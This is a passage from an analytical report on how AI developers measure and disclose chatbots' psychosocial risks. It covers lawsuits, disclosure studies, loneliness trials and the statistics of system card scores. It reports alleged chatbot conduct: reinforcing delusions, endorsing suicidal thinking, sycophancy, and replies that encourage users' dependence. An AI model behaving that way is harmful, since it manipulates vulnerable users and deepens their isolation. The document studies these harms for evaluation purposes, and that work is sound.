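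### The lawsuits

Families and former users have made much more serious claims in court, which OpenAI disputes. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but let them continue because the company put engagement first. If the Raines prove this, they will have shown that OpenAI had a warning about Adam that his family lacked.

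OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. Both sides could be partly right, since a boy who had long been at risk could still have become worse through these conversations. The number of referrals also gives some idea of how often the conversations had turned dangerous.

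In February 2026, a California judge coordinated a group of these suits that includes *Brooks v. OpenAI* (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group contains twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves.

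Another case involves a victim other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. In the resulting lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI failed to stop one of the suits, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

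The number of cases grew sharply in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen complaints filed in two days, eight by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as ways of building dependency. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, and nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel.

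Four of the new complaints came from private individuals, and one concerns the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing the plaintiffs, alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI may help cure cancer but says none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are recovering, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. In mid-October, their lawyers expected these cases to join the coordinated California proceeding, which was still accepting new cases.

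In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and make its case respectfully. A spokesperson told NPR in August 2026 that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, including those that emerge over time, to refuse requests for harmful information and to direct people to crisis services.

Lawsuits are a poor way to estimate how common a harm is, because lawyers choose the most extreme cases. But a lawsuit can force a developer to hand over chat logs and internal warnings that it would not otherwise publish. A family may have to sue to get this information, which is discouraging for people who want better system cards.

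### What companies disclose when they have a choice

The case for stricter reporting would be weaker if developers already disclosed their harmful effects on society. Reuel and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing 186 reports that developers published with their models with 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and moderators. A score of 0 meant no evaluation of the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the results.

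Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside studies on each subject, so outsiders who ignored bias were left out of the sample, while developers who ignored it scored 0. The developers' low scores are still informative on their own, as is the decline over time. Meta, for instance, reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

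The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for developers. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies stopped reporting environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad. The interviews fit the pattern in the scores, though ten are too few to establish how the whole industry behaves.

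The scores don't measure how well developers report on emotional reliance, which isn't one of the seven subjects. But they show that developers often neglect even subjects they could measure without following any users.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which have more legal force than system cards. Registered companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misstatements. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. They used language models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, checked samples by hand, and looked for matches.

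For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. These figures overstate disclosure, because one general sentence about a risk could count. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

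The 2% doesn't apply to emotional reliance, which fits best under another of the study's categories, "overreliance and unsafe use". Companies failed to disclose that type of risk in more than half of the relevant incidents. Tesla disclosed the dangers of people trusting its driver-assistance systems too much, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely didn't disclose the equivalent risks from their chatbots. OpenAI is missing from the study because it doesn't file with the SEC, although the researchers linked it to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

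Securities filings inform investors and system cards inform a wider public, so a gap in one doesn't prove a gap in the other. But the explanation Allmendinger and colleagues suggest, that companies tend to disclose a harm once someone can hold them liable for it, could apply to both. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain or sue. Someone who has slowly drifted away from their friends may not think of it as an injury, let alone one that a company is responsible for.

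Incident databases can also miss diffuse harms, because they rely on news reports. Rao and colleagues found that the risks researchers emphasise, including threats to human agency, accounted for fewer than 15% of recorded incidents. Researchers may worry too much about these risks, but we would also expect a low share if diffuse harms rarely produce a single event for a journalist to cover.

### Uncertain causes

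OpenAI's defence in the Raine case applies much more widely. People who are already lonely, delusional or suicidal may turn to chatbots because of how they feel, so finding many of them among ChatGPT's users doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users in 2025 died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 such deaths in a year even if the product had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits can't show that the real number was higher.

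The same arithmetic shows why the absence of proof is not very reassuring. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths each year. Nobody could detect a change of that size from court filings or news stories. Detecting it would require data on a very large number of users and a good comparison group.

Uncertainty about causes is a good reason not to print "ChatGPT causes loneliness" in a system card, but it doesn't justify leaving the subject out. Anthropic reports on biological weapons despite its own uncertainty, and a card could be equally open about what the developer knows and doesn't know about emotional reliance.

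Companies also have a practical reason to say less, because what they disclose can be used against them in court. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about a security incident involving its agents. A frank estimate of how many users are dependent on ChatGPT could be cited the same way. Reuel and colleagues therefore suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith. Without it, a company that measures psychosocial risks carefully may be more exposed to lawsuits than one that doesn't.

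### Lonely users and the risk of stigma

Chatbots may well help lonely people. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that the technology can help some people who are struggling. It is free, available at any hour and doesn't judge. She thinks many people avoid talking to one another because they feel they are a burden. If a card reported only the number of emotionally attached users, readers might assume that all 1.2 million would be better off without ChatGPT, even though some would be alone without it.

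The possibility that chatbots help some lonely people is a reason to measure their effects more. A survey of whether users have become lonelier will also find those who have become less lonely. Researchers can then assign some people to use a chatbot and compare them with people who don't. A developer that believes its product helps lonely people should want to publish the results.

Stigma is harder to deal with. OpenAI's example of emotional reliance is a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the model answer, ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what other people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. That might be a useful nudge for a student who has stopped seeing his friends. But a woman who cares for her husband all day and rarely gets out might feel scolded in the one place where she could complain.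 If a developer were under pressure to reduce the number of "attached" users, the easiest way would be to make ChatGPT colder to people like her.

OpenAI's definition offers some protection because it is meant to exclude healthy engagement. The company flagged 0.15% of users, far below the share of American adults who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Those figures cover different populations, but the gap suggests that OpenAI doesn't treat most emotional support as a problem. Borderline cases will remain difficult, since even clinicians disagree about some of them. Publishing the share of flagged users doesn't expose any individual. The risk to the woman caring for her husband comes from how ChatGPT responds to her once she is flagged, so a developer that reports the share should also report how often its chatbot pushes away people who only wanted to talk.

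## Whether model behaviour scores predict what happens to users

A developer whose model scores 0.976 on an emotional reliance test has shown that the model replies well to a particular set of messages. An outsider can learn about users from the score only if three more things are true. The model has to respond to real people roughly as it responds to the test messages. Its replies have to affect how attached people become to it, or how much they use it. And that attachment or use has to change something that matters in their lives, such as how lonely they are or how often they see friends.

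People who think ordinary safety testing is enough for psychosocial risks are assuming that a model's behaviour scores predict what happens to its users. If the scores do predict this, a developer can protect users by improving the model's replies. People who want studies of real users doubt that assumption. If they are right, scores could keep improving while users get lonelier, or get worse while users do fine.

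### How a model's manner affects attachment

The most direct evidence comes from a trial that gave people different versions of the same model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B acted like a friend to the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in one direction. Adding the vector made the model joke, describe feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

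People who used the friendlier versions became more attached than people who used the colder ones. On scales of 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also relied on the model slightly more and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the model's manner must have caused these differences.

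However, attachment peaked at a strength of +0.5 and fell again at +1, where the model's friendliness seems to have put people off. A test that counted friendly phrases would wrongly rate the +1 version as the riskiest. A developer that toned down an overly friendly model could therefore improve its score while making users more attached. This is a practical concern because Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was at about +0.3, not far below the peak.

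After four weeks, the trial found no measurable difference between users of the friendly and cold versions in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates are fairly precise. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over a month of short conversations is unlikely.

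Serious harm to a few people could still leave the average almost unchanged. If one participant in a hundred had got worse by one standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations, well inside that interval. A sample of 2,028 would include about three people with heightened attachment at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people at risk by comparing how each participant's enjoyment of the model changed with how their sadness at parting changed. They found that 23% came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. The researchers treat the pattern as an early signal of dependency. It is far from a diagnosis, partly because sadness at parting rose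 mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access to the model, which is a fairly normal thing to feel sad about.

In an earlier trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that does some harm.

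In its GPT-4o card, OpenAI worried that a humanlike voice would encourage attachment. In the trial, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people with text, and those with the engaging voice were the least dependent. But those comparisons adjust for how long people talked, which was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If a pleasant voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjusted comparison leaves out part of the harm the voice does. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a research summary on the website of the app veisund, reports no significant difference between the assigned conditions. On either reading, the trial provides little evidence that an expressive voice makes people dependent within a month of light use.

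People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. A developer that measured only loneliness or only dependence could therefore misjudge how its users are doing.

The trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots. Across all nine conditions, people were a little less lonely and socialised a little less by the end of the month, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

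### Heavy users

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the longer people talked to ChatGPT each day, the lonelier and more dependent they were at the end, and the less they socialised, even after the researchers accounted for where each person had started. The trial is best known for this finding about people who used ChatGPT more than they had to. Daily use averaged about five minutes but ranged from one minute to almost 28.

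This finding from the trial is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to talk for longer. A woman whose marriage breaks down in the second week may talk to ChatGPT for half an hour every night and also be lonelier by the fourth week, whatever ChatGPT says to her. The finding is useful for deciding which users to study, but it doesn't show that talking less would help them.

The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at ordinary use. OpenAI researchers and the MIT team ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for support. They compared "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of users of the same mode. A small number of users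 accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, while most people's use was neutral or practical.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses, in which the two groups were much more alike. Power users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. So a developer can't identify emotionally reliant users from usage time alone.

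Phang and colleagues found that the classifiers' results correlated with users' survey answers. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can learn about users' feelings from text alone. But those classifiers read real conversations, so OpenAI would have to show a similar correlation separately for the test scores in its cards.

Longer studies also link heavy use to worse outcomes, and again it is hard to tell which causes which. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. But those who were still using it intensively, or confiding in it, a year later tended to have lower wellbeing, and less time spent with other people in person statistically explained most of the difference.

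We would expect this if chatbots displace friends, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. Someone who had moved to a new city might have fewer friends nearby, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, without the app causing any of it. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't return, and they may have differed from those who did.

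Daniel Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Moen, people who increased their social use of chatbots went on to feel more emotionally isolated, and people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. If both patterns are real, loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

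Moen also describes a study of 1,200 Chinese students, surveyed three times about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were less lonely at the next survey, but also more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The benefit appeared only among students who already had strong support from other people, which casts doubt on the hope that chatbots will mainly help people who have nobody else.

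### Loneliness with and without a chatbot

The results of loneliness experiments depend on when researchers ask people how lonely they feel. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues asked immediately after each session. Moen reports that in their experiments, about 15 minutes with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. In a week-long experiment that 922 people completed, the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the control group after the conversation on four of the seven days. Feeling heard explained more of the effect than the chatbot's performance did.

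SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week study in which University of British Columbia researchers assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat every day with a supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers compared the students' loneliness at the beginning and end. Only those who texted another person became less lonely, and the AI companion did no better than the journal.

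These results are compatible, because a chat can make someone feel better that evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that friendlier models improved people's mood more after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month and didn't lead to better health. Developers that judge a model by how people feel at the end of a chat will therefore tend to overestimate how much it helps users.

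None of these experiments shows how chatbots affect people who have already used them for months or years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 assistant sites and checked whether participants had used their ChatGPT accounts on another device.

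Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not measurably change.

An effect of 0.10 is small. It would move a typical person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th, which they might not notice. But these were ordinary users. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

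The result is a problem for anyone who relies on reply scores, because the replies may have been fine. Some participants said that without AI they asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. If a man asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of ringing his mother, it can give a perfect answer, and a grader would be right to pass it. But many such replies could leave him with less human contact.

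This study has limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable. Those in the longer group earned $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 in the other, and more of them finished the main surveys (86% compared with 74%). The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results. The researchers' explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect itself, because 42% of people in the longer group said their social lives had changed little or not at all, and only about 8% mentioned turning to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

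The effect was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but did not depend on how much time they spent using ChatGPT each day. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, by contrast, daily time was the warning sign. Heavy daily use may mostly identify people who are already struggling, while years of use may gradually change whom people ask for help. Neither study was designed to test this.

There is good evidence that a model's manner affects how attached users become, at least for adults over the course of a month. It is much less clear whether that attachment makes people worse off. Chatbots may also make people slightly lonelier for reasons that have little to do with how the model talks.

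### When the model changes

Attachment also creates a risk that no test of a single model can measure, because developers keep replacing their models. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports another study by De Freitas and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums for Replika and ChatGPT users. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after each of two unpopular updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than the model they were used to.

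The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

These are proportions of posts, not people, and contented users have little reason to post. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are not typical and that the researchers measured language, not clinical symptoms. He also thinks attachment to an AI can be good for people by giving them a sense of security, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

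The trials give this some support. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and people were twice as likely to after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Phang and colleagues found that power users reported slightly more distress than others when ChatGPT's voice or personality changed.

OpenAI's emotional reliance scores do not measure how users cope when the company replaces a model they are attached to. When it replaced ChatGPT's default model in August 2026, the scores in its system card only compared the two models' replies.

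A change that improves the score could even hurt these users. If a developer makes its model less willing to act as someone's only friend, the new model will do better on the test, and people who relied on the old one will suddenly lose their confidant. The change may well be the right decision, but the score doesn't measure that loss.

Users' complaints don't measure safety either. People complained that GPT-5 was cold, but a version from the month of those complaints later failed about half of OpenAI's test cases for emotional reliance. Apparently a model can seem distant to users and still say things that encourage dependence.

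### Outside tests of the same behaviour

An outsider might want to know whether a score predicts what another tester would find before asking whether it predicts outcomes. ChatGPT for Teens is a good test. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on August 18 that OpenAI would automatically give stronger protections to anyone who said they were 13 to 17, or whom its system estimated to be under 18. Fortune (2026) reports that the chatbot is not supposed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings towards the user. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune that the company had identified "hypothetical cues" that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the chatbot.

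Kirk's trial suggests these cues were sensible choices. The friendlier versions expressed simulated emotion and claimed experiences of their own, and people became more attached to them. But the participants were adults, so the cues' effect on teenagers is still a hypothesis.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, ran the same tests before and after the launch. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, it called distinct experiences for minors the right direction. But its full assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rated the product an unacceptable risk overall and a high risk for human connection.

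For the part closest to emotional reliance, testers sent the same 168 prompts from two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old. Most replies after the launch were functionally the same as before. ChatGPT named a favourite colour, described things it enjoyed doing with people and agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned sleep. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably refused romantic and sexual roleplay. It pointed the teenager to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

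GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance on OpenAI's own under-18 test in August. At that rate, two runs of 168 prompts would produce about 27 bad replies out of 336, so a few alarming examples would not contradict the score. But Common Sense Media describes the risk of emotional dependence as pervasive, which 27 bad replies would hardly justify, so the two organisations must be measuring different things.

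The main difference is probably the standard. Claiming to have a favourite colour, especially with a disclaimer, doesn't clearly break OpenAI's rules against claiming consciousness or suggesting personal feelings for the user. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove all language that implies preferences, moods or constant availability, so its testers would fail replies that OpenAI's grader could reasonably pass.

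The prompts differ too. OpenAI uses deliberately difficult conversations, whereas many of Common Sense Media's prompts are messages a bored fourteen-year-old might type, such as asking the chatbot what it likes to do. A model can learn to respond carefully to a declaration of love and still chat like a friend the rest of the time. If dependence develops over hundreds of pleasant conversations, the ordinary prompts may matter more.

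OpenAI also tests a model with the teenage protections switched on, but a teenager who signs up may not get them. Common Sense Media's testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over a week about middle school, puberty and needing lifts from their parents. In some prompts, the testers said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teenage version, so the 0.921 score does not apply to a teenager in that position.

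Common Sense Media's test also has weaknesses. The organisation did not calculate how often its raters agreed with one another. Its two rounds of testing were weeks apart, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second, so a change in the model could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the teenage settings. The testers were adults playing teenagers. Like OpenAI, they measured what ChatGPT wrote, not how it affected users.

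Some of their results are very hard to interpret without outcome data. Among 201 prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23% after the launch, but the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Common Sense Media treats the fall in hotline referrals as a failure. It may be right, particularly for suicide and self-harm, where the share naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. But we would need to know how often teenagers call the hotline, and how often they talk to a trusted adult, to tell whether the new replies protect them better or worse overall.

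Independent benchmarks also don't test whether their scores predict what happens to users. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 test messages, written with the help of language models and based on Reddit posts by people who described ChatGPT as a companion. In a typical message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. An automated grader rated whether each reply reinforced the companionship, for example by flattering the user or claiming feelings, or set a boundary, for example by recommending other people.

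All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 reinforced it most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. These are 2025 models, so the results don't show how today's compare. The more lasting finding is that a model's ranking depends on the subject, which a single score for emotional reliance would hide. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed problems such as anxiety or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries with those users.

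The judge could also affect the results. Kaffee and colleagues used one model to judge one reply per message. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reran the benchmark's categories with three judges, and all three gave different ratings in about 1.6% of cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure excludes cases in which two judges agreed and the third did not.

The benchmarks can also differ on what counts as a good reply. INTIMA counts follow-up questions that keep a user talking as a way of reinforcing companionship. Common Sense Media found that such questions fell from virtually all of ChatGPT's replies in crisis conversations before the launch to 13% after it. It criticised the change because clinicians would use a question like "Are you safe right now?" to find out how urgent the danger is. The same change could therefore count as progress under INTIMA and as a decline under Common Sense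 Media's assessment. Both testers have a plausible theory about what helps people, but neither has tested it on users.

### A trial that would settle the point

None of the trials above compared models by their system card scores, so nobody can tell from them what a difference of 0.03 on OpenAI's test means for users. A developer could find out by randomly assigning volunteers to model versions with different scores and measuring what happens to the volunteers.

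In August 2026, OpenAI had a good opportunity to test whether behaviour scores predict what happens to users. It was replacing the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about 0.03 lower on emotional reliance in simulated conversations. OpenAI could have asked for volunteers, moved half of them to Sol and left the other half on the old model for three months. Both models had passed OpenAI's release checks, so nobody would have had to use a chatbot the company considered unsafe. The volunteers could have answered the same questions about loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use that OpenAI helped to ask in 2025. The trial would also have shown how people attached to the old model coped with losing it.

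A trial large enough to detect small effects would need only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Roughly 1,600 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about what Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness. For an effect half as large, it would need about 6,300 in each group.

Finding enough users with signs of heightened attachment would be harder. By OpenAI's estimate, a random sample of 12,600 users would include only about 19 of them in a given week. The company would have to recruit them deliberately, with clinicians watching for anyone who got worse and a rule for stopping early. That would make the trial more delicate, but without these users it could miss the harm it was looking for.

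Two commercial models also differ in many ways besides their scores. If Sol's users became lonelier, the cause might be its speed, or that it was better at answering questions they used to ask their friends. A developer could control for these differences by steering one model to several levels of friendliness, as Kirk and colleagues did, and running its own emotional reliance test on each version. It would then learn whether people become most dependent on the version with the worst score. In Kirk's trial, people did not become most dependent on the friendliest model.

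The trial should also have a group that uses no chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) shows how to set one up. The researchers assign people either to chat with Replika or to do something that doesn't involve AI, and check every day that they are complying.

If people with lower-scoring versions became lonelier or more dependent, outsiders would have good reason to care about the scores in system cards, and would know roughly how much each point matters. If the versions made no difference, even to people who were already attached, developers could reasonably spend less effort on raising scores that are already close to 1. If chatbot users ended up lonelier than people without one, whichever version they had, better replies would not solve the problem, and a card that reported only on replies would not reveal it.

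## What a checkable metric would have to report

A trial with volunteers takes months, but a developer has to publish something at launch. Sceptics doubt that a number about emotional reliance is worth publishing, because the problem is rare, people disagree about what it looks like, and small changes to a test can move the score. The figures published so far suggest they are partly right. Outsiders can't check many of these figures, though often only because the developer left out another number it already had.

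### Messages and conversations

OpenAI counts acceptable messages in its multi-turn test, and Anthropic counts acceptable conversations. If 98% of a model's replies are acceptable, every conversation has 30 replies, and failures are independent, the same transcripts would score 98% when counted by message and about 55% (0.98 to the power of 30) when counted by conversations without any failure.

Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure could be far from 55%. At a message score of 98%, a 30-reply conversation contains 0.6 bad replies on average. If each failed conversation had only one bad reply, 40% of conversations would be clean. If each had three, 80% would be clean, and if all 30 replies were bad, 98% would be. Someone who knows only the message score can therefore only place the conversation score between 40% and 98%.

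Converting a per-conversation score to a per-message score is just as uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API. If failures were independent, about 95% of its replies would be appropriate in ten-reply conversations, and 98% in 30-reply ones. Both are higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 90% on OpenAI's self-harm test, though the two companies also use different cases and rules. Neither company gives conversation lengths for these tests, so readers can't even put the percentages on the same scale.

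A developer that has graded every message can calculate both scores from the same results. OpenAI already uses a strict count in its multi-turn jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra, where the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt by an attacker. The two scores can differ widely. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on items from 19 public safety benchmarks, presenting each item in several reworded or more elaborate forms. When they counted only the worst result for each item instead of averaging all of them, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

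### Sample size

Anthropic gives the 60% a margin of ± 14 percentage points. It doesn't state in the mental health section of its card how many conversations the result is based on or what the margin represents. If the margin is a 95% interval from the usual formula for a proportion, and the conversations are independent, then 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) = 0.14, and n is about 47. If the margin is one standard error instead, n is about 12.

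The earlier Mythos 5 scored 54% ± 14. The newer model's lead is 6 ± 20 points (for independent results, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins), so it could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better. Anthropic's description of the two models as comparable is fair, but the result is very weak evidence that they are equally safe. With 47 conversations per model, a difference would have to be about 28 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a six-point difference that reliably would take roughly 1,060 conversations per model.

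A small test can still detect a large effect. The claude.ai system prompt raised the score from 60% to 94%, a gain of 34 ± 16 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Perfect scores need more caution. Claude Fable 5 scored 100% on the same test on claude.ai, and Anthropic reports no margin of error for that score. If that test also had about 47 conversations, a model that failed 6% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

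A system card should give the number of scenarios in a test as well as the number of conversations, because the number of conversations alone can make the test look more precise than it is. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Conversations from the same scenario share a persona and tactics, so they will tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.3, the 160 conversations would be equivalent to about 43 independent ones, and generating thousands more from the same scenarios would never raise that above about 53. A precise test of emotional reliance therefore needs many different scenarios, such as a widower, a student who has just moved away and a woman caring for her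 husband.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports that the share of bad messages on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 3.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI says the rise was not statistically significant but, as in its August card, does not state how many messages it graded.

The same card is clearer about single replies, which OpenAI compares using an exact McNemar test. Both models get the same prompts, and the test looks only at those where one model passes and the other fails. This usually detects a difference with fewer prompts than comparing two separate samples. OpenAI doesn't name the method it used for the simulated conversations. These diverge after the first reply, but a developer could still compare the two models scenario by scenario.

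### Rare cases

Prevalence is harder to measure than replies. Assume that 0.15% of users are emotionally reliant, which is the share OpenAI estimated to show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. Assume also that a classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, it would produce these results:

| | Reliant | Not reliant | Total |
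|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 999 | 2,349 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 997,501 | 997,651 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is right in only about 57% of the cases it flags, although it makes very few mistakes overall. A developer that published the flagged share would report 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

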